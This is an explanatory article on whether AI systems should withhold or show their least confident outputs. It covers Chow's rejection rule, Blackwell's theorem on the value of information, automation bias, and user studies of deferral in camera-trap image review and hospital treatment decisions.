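# Withholding or showing an AI system's least certain outputs

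## What withholding and showing mean, and how each can help or harm

AI systems that label images, estimate risks or answer questions are more reliable on some cases than on others, and most can roughly estimate how likely each output is to be right. This estimate is called a confidence score. A model that sorts wildlife photographs may give its label for one picture a score of 99% and its label for the next a score of 55%. Whoever builds a product around the model has to decide whether to withhold the 55% label from the user or show it, with or without a sign of how uncertain it is.

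Whether to withhold or show an uncertain output matters because a person usually acts on what the system provides, as when a doctor chooses a treatment or a loan officer grants or refuses credit. A doubtful output may give the person a clue they lacked, but it may also lead them to abandon a correct judgement. Since the 1950s, engineers have studied when a machine should decline to answer, and statisticians have studied the value of extra information for about as long. Both lines of work have produced exact results, which seem at first to conflict.

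### The range of options

Suppose an app identifies mushrooms from photographs. For one photograph, the model gives 60% to the field mushroom, which is edible, and 35% to the yellow stainer, a poisonous lookalike. The builder can choose from at least six policies, listed here roughly from least disclosure to most.

| Policy | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Silent withholding | Nothing, and no sign that the model had a guess |
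| Announced abstention | "No identification: confidence too low" |
| Coarse label | "Possibly poisonous" |
| Set of possible answers | "Field mushroom or yellow stainer" |
| Output with confidence score | "Field mushroom, 60%" |
| Bare output | "Field mushroom" |

The bare output comes last because the system neither withholds nor qualifies the answer. It still gives less information than the scored version, and both are worse for a forager than the set, because only that row includes the poisonous species.

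Some of these policies have other names in the literature. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares "selective abstention", which hides an uncertain prediction from the decision-maker, with "selective friction", which shows the prediction beside a yellow flag. The flag is a coarse label, and a language model can do something similar in words by hedging, which means adding phrases that mark its answer as uncertain. Sets of answers often come from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to make the sets large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 95% of the time (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*). Hard cases produce larger sets, and a set of twelve possible mushrooms is in effect an abstention.

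Deferral means passing a case to a person to decide, and it is compatible with every row of the table. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) separates the notice that the system has deferred from the system's own prediction, which designers tend to bundle together. The person can receive both, only one, or neither.

### Selective classification and Chow's rule

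The engineering work goes by the name of selective classification. A selective classifier has two parts, a model that produces an answer and a rule that decides whether to release it. The usual rule is a threshold: release the answer if its confidence score is high enough, otherwise abstain. Two numbers describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which the system gives an output. *Selective risk* is the error rate on those cases alone. In symbols, with g = 1 when the system answers,

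coverage = P(g = 1), selective risk = P(answer is wrong | g = 1).

Suppose a model handles 100 cases and its confidence scores are accurate. It is 98% confident on 50 cases, 90% on 20, 65% on another 20 and 50% on the last 10. The expected errors in the four groups are then 1, 2, 7 and 5.

| Threshold | Coverage | Expected errors released | Selective risk | Total cost if each abstention costs 0.2 |
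|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15 | 15% | 15 |
| 60% | 90% | 10 | 11.1% | 12 |
| 80% | 70% | 3 | 4.3% | 9 |
| 95% | 50% | 1 | 2% | 11 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold, and is the standard way to show how well a system can identify its own mistakes. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. A smaller area is better. The curve does not determine which threshold to choose, since a builder can make the error rate look excellent by having the system answer almost nothing.

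Choosing a confidence threshold requires setting a penalty for abstaining. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and d to an abstention. If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it carries an expected penalty of 1 − p, and withholding it carries a penalty of d. The system should therefore answer only when p is at least 1 − d. With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The system releases an answer at 90% confidence, because the expected penalty is only 0.1, and withholds one at 65%, because the expected penalty of 0.35 is greater than 0.2. The total in the table's last column is also lowest at the 80% threshold.

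In a yes-or-no problem, the rule is to answer "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer "no" when it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that finer differences in probability don't matter to the rule, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes". If d is 0.5 or more, a yes-or-no system never gains by abstaining, because a guess is already right half the time.

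Chow's rule needs scores with good *calibration*, which means that stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. Of all outputs with a score of 70%, for example, about 70% should be correct. An overconfident model might assign 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time. The rule would release them at an expected loss of 0.3 each, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 0.2. Engineers can often correct such scores by rescaling them using a sample of cases with known answers. Rabanser stresses that rescaling does not change the risk–coverage curve if the scores stay in the same order. It helps the builder find the right threshold, but it does not help a model that ranks its mistakes above its correct answers. Sargeant and colleagues note that calibration over a whole population can also hide miscalibration within a group, so the same threshold withholds too much for one group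 and too little for another.

Chow's rule has a larger limitation as a guide to what to show people. It treats d as a fixed penalty and doesn't account for what happens after an abstention. In most products, a person then decides the case. If that person is wrong 30% of the time on such cases, d is at least 0.3, even without counting anyone's time, and the threshold drops to 0.7 or lower. The rule also compares only the machine deciding with the person deciding alone. It leaves out the case where the person sees the machine's doubtful answer before deciding.

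### The case for showing: Blackwell's theorem

The argument for showing rests on a theorem about the value of information. The statistician David Blackwell proved it for a finite number of outcomes in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and without that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Suppose A and B are two signals about an unknown fact. B is a *garbling* of A if someone could produce B from A by discarding detail or adding noise, without looking at the fact itself. An ideal reasoner updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then takes the best action given those beliefs. According to the theorem, such a reasoner does at least as well with A as with B in every possible decision problem if and only if B is a garbling of A.

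Anyone who has the richer signal can discard part of it and act as though they had only the poorer one, so they can always do at least as well as someone with the poorer signal. Someone with only the poorer signal cannot recover the richer one, because "a garbling cannot restore what it discards," as QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* puts it.

Withholding is a garbling, because the filter replaces every output that scores below a threshold with the same blank. For an ideal reasoner, this can only lose value, and the loss can be large even when the withheld output looks nearly worthless. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI draw on separate evidence, and each catches 70% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the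 healthy. After a flag from one of them, the patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. After flags from both, the chance is 83.1%. A confidence filter with almost any threshold would withhold the AI's flag at 6.5%, so a doctor who already suspected the disease would not learn that the AI had flagged it too.

The same reasoning separates announced abstention from silent withholding. Suppose a program examines 100 X-ray images of welds and flags 10 as cracked with high confidence. Another 10 have a calibrated 40% chance of a crack, and the other 80 have a 1% chance. If the program silently withholds the 40% outputs, the inspector has 90 unflagged images that contain 4.8 cracks on average. Ten extra inspections chosen at random from these would reach about half a crack on average. If the program announces its abstentions, the inspector can spend the ten inspections on those images and reach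 4 cracks on average, still without seeing the program's guesses. A user who knows the abstention rule can also infer a range for the model's probability from an abstention alone. Under the yes-or-no version of Chow's rule with d = 0.2, that range is 20% to 80%.

An announced abstention can be more useful than a bare answer. QuantEcon's lecture includes a signal with three values that can be read as "yes", "unsure" and "no". These occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time respectively when the truth is yes, and 10%, 30% and 60% when it is no. "Unsure" is equally likely either way, so it gives no information about the truth. The lecture then builds a two-valued signal by replacing each "unsure" with "yes" or "no" on a coin toss. Starting from even odds, a user who sees "yes" should be 86% sure with the three-valued signal but only 75% sure with the two-valued one. A system that must always answer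 mixes its guesses with its well-founded answers in the same way.

A doubtful output usually leans one way or the other, and then neither policy is a garbling of the other, because the bare answer shows the lean but hides the doubt, while abstention does the opposite. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), "there is no context-free ranking" for such pairs. Someone who will act on a 30% risk and someone who will act only on a 90% risk may need different displays. In many problems, coarse labels and sets of answers are also not garblings of each other, which is a reason to distrust general claims that one of them is better. For ideal reasoners, the answer with its full score does rank highest in a yes-or-no problem, because every other row of the mushroom table could be computed from it.

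### What the theorem assumes about the user

The theorem assumes that the user gives the output the correct weight and that attending to it takes no time or effort. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) drops the first assumption. It shows that the guarantee depends on the user choosing the best action at every belief the new information could produce. If the user turns beliefs into actions by any other fixed rule, better information can lead to worse decisions, and the paper gives the exact mathematical condition for when it does.

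For example, suppose needless treatment and missed disease are equally bad, so a doctor should treat only when disease is more likely than not. In practice, the doctor treats whenever the chance exceeds 30%. Without any AI output, the doctor puts every patient's chance at 20%, treats no one, and is wrong 20% of the time. Now the doctor sees an accurate score, which is 40% for a third of the patients and 10% for the rest. The doctor treats the 40% group and is wrong about 60% of them, which raises the overall error rate to 26.7%. An ideal reasoner would have ignored the score here and still been wrong only 20% of the time.

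Research on AI assistance often discusses two ways people give a machine's output the wrong weight. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow the output even when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* is giving the output less weight than its accuracy deserves. For single decisions, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

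Automation bias can leave people worse off than if they had seen nothing, and it should do the most harm with doubtful outputs, since they contain the most errors. Under-reliance mostly wastes the output. However, Bondi and colleagues cite evidence that people may come to distrust a system after seeing it make mistakes. In the 100-case example above, a user who sees everything meets 15 errors in 100 outputs, while a user who sees only the outputs that pass the 80% threshold meets 3 in 70. If the extra errors lead the user to discount the whole system, showing the weak outputs makes the strong ones less useful, which counts in favour of withholding.

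Amin and colleagues express the weighting problem in one equation, which holds for squared error and related ways of scoring decisions. The gain from showing an AI output equals the value an ideal user would extract from it, minus a penalty for how far the actual user's decisions depart from the ideal ones. Showing the output does harm when the penalty exceeds that value. They study one source of the penalty in detail, which is counting shared evidence twice. For example, a doctor who suspects a tumour from a scan may treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation, although both judgements rest on the same shadow in the same scan. A user who makes this mistake still gains from seeing the output when the AI's evidence barely overlaps with their own. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes this user's decisions worse, and withholding is best until the AI becomes accurate enough. With heavy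 overlap, the user never gains. These results come from a mathematical model in which the user always neglects the overlap, and they do not measure how often real doctors do so.

Because attention isn't free, a doubtful output can harm even a user who reasons perfectly, by ending their search too early. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much effort to spend on further checking. The paper judges the outcome by the quality of the final action, leaving out that effort. If the unknown fact has only two possible values, advice never lowers this quality on average, but with three values it can. In the paper's medical example, the patient may be low-risk, seriously ill, or someone whom the treatment would harm. Without advice, the doctor would have ordered tests before choosing a treatment. Advice can shift the doctor's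 beliefs just enough that the tests no longer seem worthwhile, even though their results would have improved the choice.

Showing doubtful outputs can also overload the reader. Each one takes time to read, and time spent on a weak suspicion leaves less for a strong one. Repeated warnings also lose their effect. Sargeant and colleagues list the frequency of flags among the factors that affect whether a yellow flag prompts scrutiny or becomes less effective.

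### A worked example: when does showing help?

All this comes down to a count of changed minds. Suppose a system has set aside its doubtful cases, each with two possible answers. On these cases the user alone is right 70% of the time and the model 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, the expected numbers are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User right** | 42 | 28 |
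| **User wrong** | 18 | 12 |

If the system withholds its output, the user gets 70 cases right. If it shows the output, nothing changes in the 54 cases where the user and the model agree. Among the 46 where they disagree, the user can make a good switch, from a wrong answer to the model's right one, in up to 18 cases, and a bad switch, from a right answer to the model's wrong one, in up to 28.

If the user switches to the model's answer in half of all disagreements, chosen at random, there are 9 good switches and 14 bad ones per 100 cases, and accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. With the same model and the same scores, if the user instead switches in 60% of the cases where only the model is right and 20% of those where only the user is right, there are 10.8 good switches and 5.6 bad ones, and accuracy rises from 70% to 75.2%.

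Showing an output helps when users switch from a wrong answer to a right one more often than the reverse. Let g be the rate of switching when only the model is right, and b the rate when only the user is right. In this example, showing helps if 18g > 28b, so the user must switch more than about 1.56 times as often when only the model is right as when only the user is. A user who cannot tell these cases apart (g = b) gains only if the model is more accurate than they are on them. An output with a 60% chance of being right would help such a user if their unaided accuracy were 50%. No single confidence threshold suits everyone, because an output that misleads an expert may help a novice.

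One source of the ability to discriminate is the user's knowledge of their own doubt. Suppose the 70% is an average over two kinds of case, half on which the user is right 90% of the time and half on which the user is guessing at 50%. An ideal reasoner who can tell the two kinds apart keeps their own answer in the first half, takes the model's in the second, and reaches 75%. This is an example of Blackwell's guarantee. If the user could not tell them apart, the ideal policy would be to ignore the model and stay at 70%. The model's confidence cannot substitute for the user's knowledge of their own doubt. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that even when both parties are well calibrated, calibration alone does not determine when to defer to one or the other, because that depends on how their predictions and errors coincide.

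The condition also affects how researchers should measure reliance. A common measure is the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to the AI's. The discriminating user above switches in 36% of disagreements. Someone who switched at random in 36% of disagreements would have the same switch fraction but end at 66.4%, nearly nine points lower. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) avoids this problem by recording, for each disagreement, who was right initially and whether the user changed their answer.

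Always showing an AI's output can make people more or less accurate, depending on the task. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier experiments in which people judged the same items with and without AI help. On emails that might be fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time unaided and 76% when they always saw the model's label. On blurred images with 16 possible categories, always showing a set of likely answers raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. The researchers then trained a policy to predict, item by item, whether showing the output would reduce the user's chance of error. On the emails, accuracy under this policy reached about 81% when it could show labels for at most 30% of items. A rival policy that offered help on the most uncertain items never beat showing nothing. The researchers' explanation is that uncertainty measures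 how hard a case is, rather than how much the person gains by seeing the output.

Estimating that quantity requires records of people deciding both with and without the output, and most builders have only one kind. The quantity can also change with how the output is delivered. In follow-up studies with 545 people, Giacchetta and colleagues found that participants followed the email model's advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% of the time when the policy showed it to them.

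## Camera-trap images: telling people the AI is unsure without giving its guess

Wildlife researchers leave cameras in the field that take a picture whenever something moves nearby. About seven in ten of the pictures contain no animal, because wind and heat also set the cameras off, and someone has to remove the empty ones before anyone can identify species. Bondi and colleagues used this task to separate the effect of telling people the AI was too unsure to decide from the effect of telling them what it would have guessed.

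The pictures came from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label camera-trap photographs, and the consensus of several volunteers counts as the right answer. A group of AI models gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. If the score falls inside a chosen interval, the system defers to a person, and otherwise it decides alone. To set the interval, the researchers tried many pairs of endpoints and kept the pair with the best combined accuracy, using volunteers' past labels to estimate how accurate people would be. This resembles the yes-or-no version of Chow's rule, with people's recorded errors counted in the penalty for abstaining.

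The chosen setting defers about 1% of pictures. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a project processing 20 memory cards a month would need at most three hours of human checking, compared with about 302 hours if people looked at every picture. In a test set of about 150,000 pictures, the system deferred 1,297. The model's guesses were right on 57.7% of these and on 97.8% of the rest. It was wrong on about 550 of the deferred pictures and on more than 3,000 that nobody would check, so even a perfect message to the reviewer could fix only a small part of the system's errors.

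### Four messages

The researchers recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person judged 80 pictures on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". The system had deferred all 80, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Each participant saw 20 pictures with each of four messages, which differed in whether they included a deferral notice ("AI model deferred") and whether they included the model's prediction.

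| Message with the picture | Policy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Silent withholding | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice only | Announced abstention | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | Bare output | about 56.5% |
| Notice and prediction | Output marked as uncertain | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report. Accuracy was 60.4% with the notice and 57.4% without it (p < 0.001). It was 57.8% with the prediction and 60.2% without it (p = 0.003). Random guessing would score 50%, so the pictures were hard whichever message people saw.

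### Why the notice may have helped

The message "AI model deferred" doesn't indicate whether there is an animal, so the gain probably came from how people looked at the picture. Bondi and colleagues believe that participants took the message to mean the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. This is plausible for camera-trap pictures, where the animal may be a few pixels on the horizon and a second look can find it. But it is still a guess, and the researchers recommend that later studies collect timing data.

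The result also may not carry over to a working system. Every participant saw pictures with and without the notice in the same session. They may have spent more effort on the marked pictures and less on the others, in which case the 3.5-point gap overstates what the notice adds. In practice, a reviewer would see only deferred pictures, all with the same notice, and would have no unmarked ones for contrast. A cleaner test would give one group the notice on every picture and another group no notices.

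### Why the prediction hurt

Showing people only the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the model got right, compared with showing no message. It lowered their accuracy on pictures the model got wrong by 8.7 points, from 50.6% to 41.9%, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Wrong predictions probably had a larger effect than correct ones mainly because people and the model tend to fail on the same pictures, rather than because people trusted the model more when it was wrong. With no message, people were already right on about 66% of the pictures the model got right, but on only about 51% of those it got wrong. Per 100 judgements, a correct prediction therefore had about 34 wrong answers to fix, while an incorrect one had about 51 right answers to spoil. Dividing the two effects by these numbers gives a net switching rate of about 15% when the model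 was right and 17% when it was wrong. People followed good and bad guesses about equally often, and with rates this similar, the switching condition for showing to help is met only if the model is more accurate than the user.

Bondi and colleagues also measured conformity, the increase in the share of people agreeing with the model when they could see its prediction. The increase averaged 8 percentage points, but it was 11.6 points for judgements people made with low confidence and 4.5 for those they made with high confidence (p = 0.014). Relying on advice when unsure is sensible if the adviser makes its mistakes on other cases, but here the model's mistakes were largely on the pictures that people also found hard.

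The practice session may have made this worse. Participants first worked through ten examples with the model's help, and it was right on nine. In the main task it was right on half. Someone who then read "AI model predicts no animal present", without a notice that the model was unsure, had reason to treat the prediction as about 90% reliable.

The results for the combined message partly fit this explanation. When people saw both the notice and the prediction, wrong predictions no longer pushed them below chance, but accuracy was still about three points lower than with the notice alone. If little of that loss came from pictures the model got wrong, most of it must have come from pictures it got right. The message "AI model deferred, but predicts an animal" may have made some people doubt a correct guess, though the averages only suggest this.

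People and AI systems also make the same errors on tasks other than identifying animals in savannah photographs. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model, GPT-5-mini, with human raters on questions that included general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority vote 49.9%. The raters were right on less than a third of the questions the model got wrong. They would have been right on about half if their errors had been independent of the model's. The overlap was smaller in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which studied AI fact-checks. On the AI's least confident verdicts, unaided people were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong.

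A confidence score can also be less useful when people and the AI make the same errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

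### Would the prediction still hurt at the model's real accuracy?

The 80 pictures consisted of 20 correctly detected animals, 20 correctly identified empty scenes, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, according to slides from a talk by the lead author, Bondi-Kelly, in *Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*. The model was therefore right on half of them, compared with 57.7% of all deferred pictures. This non-random sample makes the comparison between right and wrong predictions cleaner, but it makes showing the prediction look worse than it would be in use.

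Bondi and colleagues do not correct for this, but their two effects are enough for a rough calculation. If the model is right on a share p of the deferred pictures, the expected change in accuracy from showing the prediction alone, in percentage points, is

5.1p − 8.7(1 − p).

This is zero when p = 8.7 / 13.8, or about 63%. It gives a loss of 1.8 points at the experiment's 50% and about 0.7 points at the real 57.7%. Each participant judged only about ten pictures of each kind under each message, so chance could easily explain a difference that small. On a realistic mix of deferred pictures, the bare prediction may have made almost no difference.

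With the same reweighting, people who saw no message were about 60% accurate, only two points above the model's own guesses. If the notice does raise accuracy by 3.5 points, it adds more than handing the pictures to a person does.

The 63% figure is a limited guide for builders because it assumes that people would follow the model equally often whatever its accuracy, though they might trust it more after seeing it succeed. It also compares the prediction alone with no message. A builder who already plans to include the notice is deciding whether to add the prediction, which lowered people's accuracy by about three points. If that drop came mostly from pictures the model got right, a more accurate model would not remove it.

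In Jain and colleagues' roughly comparable fact-checking study, the AI was right on 60.5% of its least confident verdicts, close to the break-even point for the camera-trap images. Showing people the verdict with the AI's reasoning helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and made no significant difference overall.

### How far the result carries

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific findings will hold for other datasets, other ways of using AI or people with more expertise. They gave the same survey to two specialists who work with the Serengeti pictures, too few to support conclusions about specialists in general. The notice improved accuracy for both, but the four messages interacted slightly differently than they had for the online participants.

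The number of pictures is also a limitation. The main statistical tests treat participants as the sample, so they are evidence about how other people would respond to these 80 pictures, but much weaker evidence about responses to other pictures. Pictures were randomly assigned to messages in only four ways, each used for about 50 participants, so some of the difference could be due to which pictures happened to receive the notice.

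Few studies have followed this up directly. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found only a handful of studies on how deferral affects the thinking of the people who receive the cases. The closest to a second test of the notice is a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues. According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Pesenti and colleagues say the experiment compared cases the AI had actually deferred with cases picked at random. The finding therefore supports deferral more than it supports announcing it, and suggests that a notice is not always necessary.

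Evidence on showing the AI's guess for deferred cases is mixed. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* describes a pilot study with the opposite result from the Serengeti study.

In this 2024 paper, guidance from a language model improved every participant's accuracy. Participants could also tell good guidance from bad, in that whether they changed their answer depended on whether the model was right. The Serengeti participants saw only a one-line prediction, which gave them little to help them judge whether it was right.

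Xu and colleagues also found a benefit, but for a different reason. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on the rest, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Following the model helped people because it was more accurate than they were, but they did not become good at catching its mistakes.

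Telling people that the AI is unsure without giving its guess also has drawbacks. Pesenti and colleagues cite an argument by Banerjee and colleagues (2024) that deferral leaves the expert to resolve the hardest cases with no help from the model. Deferral also changes the mix of cases a person sees, and in Pesenti and colleagues' own experiment the mix affected accuracy. They asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth images when half the images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were smooth.

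The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a fairly even mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the two lopsided groups, participants who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. The Serengeti system also shifts the mix, since 46% of its deferred pictures contain animals, compared with about 30% of camera-trap pictures in general. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test such a warning in their experiment.

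## Hospital treatment decisions when the AI withholds its wrong predictions

A patient who arrives at hospital struggling to breathe may need several AI predictions, whereas a camera-trap picture needs only one. The cause may be pneumonia, heart failure, a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or more than one of these, and an AI system may be reliable about one and unreliable about another. If it withholds only the unreliable predictions, the doctor sees an incomplete set, such as scores for heart failure and COPD and a notice in place of the pneumonia score. Jabbour and colleagues, who first posted their study in August 2025, tested how clinicians treat patients when they see such a set.

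The same team had already found that clinicians are poor at catching an AI's mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported that systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. Withholding the bad predictions is a natural next step. Evaluations of this approach usually assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides as if there were no AI. Some studies, such as *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulate the clinician and leave the study of how real clinicians react to later work.

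### The experiment

The researchers wrote 45 short case descriptions, or vignettes, from the records of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each included the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to decide which of the three conditions were responsible. A patient could have any combination of them, or none.

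The 259 participants were US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, nearly all working in hospital medicine. Each assessed nine patients, rating how likely each diagnosis was and choosing treatments. The three conditions need different drugs, typically antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and corticosteroids for COPD.

All participants judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 participants to see all the model's predictions and 134 to selective prediction, the study's term for withholding some of them. Each prediction was a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the model predicted that the condition was present. When a score was withheld, participants instead read that the model defers to them.

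The AI made 135 predictions, one for each of three conditions in 45 patients. The researchers compared these with the true diagnoses and chose 28 to withhold. About one in ten of the withheld predictions were right, compared with 91% of the other 107, which both groups saw. Participants in the selective-prediction group encountered fewer than four withheld predictions each, on average.

Before continuing, this group had to pass a knowledge check on what a deferral means. Wrong options included that the model predicts the patient has the condition and that it predicts the patient doesn't. The correct option was that the model may favor either answer but is giving no input, so clinicians should assess the condition on their own.

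### More missed treatments

The main results concern treatment decisions for the 28 conditions on which the model was mostly wrong. Here a false negative means the clinician did not give a needed treatment, and a false positive means the clinician gave an unneeded one.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| False negatives | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
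| False positives | 40% | 55%* | 41% |

*Significantly different from no AI (p < 0.05).

Clinicians who saw the AI's wrong predictions gave more needless treatments and missed more necessary ones. Withholding those predictions brought needless treatments back to the baseline but left missed treatments as common as when the predictions were shown. The seven-point drop in accuracy, from 62% to 55%, was not significant, but the 11-point rise in missed treatments was. The researchers' summary reports that rise as a 35% increase, measured relative to the starting rate of 31%.

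Error rates of 41% and 42% would imply an accuracy of 58% or 59%, but the reported accuracy is 55%, probably because the estimates come from separate statistical models. Differences of a few points in this table therefore mean little.

On the 107 mostly correct predictions, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% when participants saw every prediction and 83% under selective prediction. Both gains were significant. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the errors withheld. Selective prediction was therefore probably the best of the three policies, even though clinicians did not treat a withheld prediction as neutral.

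### Did clinicians read silence as "no"?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. The knowledge check doesn't rule this out, since choosing the right definition on an instruction page is easier than applying it several patients later. The resulting mistake would be what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls an omission error, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt them.

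Their other suggestion is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind more easily. Seeing scores only for heart failure and COPD may lead clinicians to think less about pneumonia. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly warns that a plausible diagnosis from an AI can make clinicians less likely to consider less common alternatives. However, participants had to rate every diagnosis, so they cannot simply have forgotten the one without a score.

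One comparison favours the first explanation. When a patient had a condition and the model was wrong about it, the model predicted "absent". Participants who saw every prediction therefore mostly saw a false "no" for these patients, and they missed 41% of the needed treatments. Participants who saw the deferral notice instead missed 42%.

If clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean "no", they should also have given fewer needless treatments than they did without AI, but they did not. Their diagnoses fit this explanation better. Compared with no AI, false positive diagnoses fell from 28% to 21% under selective prediction and false negative diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, while accuracy barely changed. A general lean towards "no" would produce this pattern, although neither change in error rate was significant.

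A further experiment could separate the two explanations by withholding all three predictions for some patients. The extra misses should disappear if they are due to availability, where the displayed scores bring other conditions to mind, but remain if clinicians take a missing prediction to mean "no". Researchers could also ask participants to guess the withheld score. Guesses well below the condition's true rate would be direct evidence that participants take a missing prediction to mean "no".

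The existing data might also help, because if availability is responsible, the misses should cluster in patients for whom a visible score pointed to some other disease. But that pattern would be ambiguous, since a doctor who has found one good explanation for breathlessness has some reason to think a second less likely. That inference is risky in these patients. *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly* (Ray, Birolleau and colleagues, 2006) studied 514 patients aged 65 or over at a Paris emergency department and found that nearly half had more than one diagnosis.

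### Training and earlier use of AI

The researchers also compared types of clinician but didn't test for significance because the groups were too small. The first three columns show treatment accuracy on the 28 mostly wrong predictions. The last column shows the percentage-point rise in missed treatments from no AI to selective prediction.

| Group | No AI | All shown | Selective prediction | Rise in missed treatments |
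|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% | 11 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% | 10 |
| Had used decision-support tools (78) | 61% | 52% | 61% | 2 |
| Had not used them (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% | 13 |

Wrong predictions did more harm to the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training, and withholding those predictions helped them more. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount for both professions, so longer training did not seem to protect against this.

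Earlier use of decision-support tools may have helped participants benefit from withholding. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that experienced users better understand an AI's weaknesses, but they point out that these participants were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. Being a physician probably doesn't explain the difference, since physicians as a whole gained little from withholding, but age or chance could. The experience was also often slight, as 30 of the 78 experienced participants said they used such tools rarely or never.

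Selective prediction also made patients seem harder to diagnose. On a four-point scale, average perceived difficulty was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with selective prediction. In the camera-trap study, by contrast, the deferral notice was associated with higher accuracy, perhaps because looking at a photograph again helps more than rereading a vignette.

### The no-AI cases always came first

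The order of the cases weakens the main finding. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all predictions or only some, so the comparison between those two groups is sound. But the baseline comes from the same people at the start of the session. If clinicians grew tired or less inclined to treat as the survey went on, missed treatments would rise in both groups regardless of what the AI showed them. The rates of missed treatment, 31% at the start and 41% and 42% with the AI, are compatible with that.

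Fatigue probably does not fully explain the rise in missed treatments, because there was no such rise among the mostly correct predictions, which participants also saw late in the session. But accurate advice could have masked the effect of fatigue there. A third group working through all nine patients without AI would have shown whether fatigue was responsible. Without that comparison, the rise is good evidence of a problem but weaker evidence that the deferral notice caused it.

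### Withholding errors and withholding doubts

No hospital could withhold predictions as this experiment did, because that requires knowing the diagnosis in advance. Jabbour and colleagues chose this method so that they could study people's reactions without also testing how well a model detects its own errors. They included a few correct predictions among those withheld, but the filter was still nearly perfect.

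Real filters can be far worse, as Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found with intensive-care data in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*. They trained models to predict 25 conditions from patient records and chest X-rays, then withheld the most uncertain predictions. They measured quality by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

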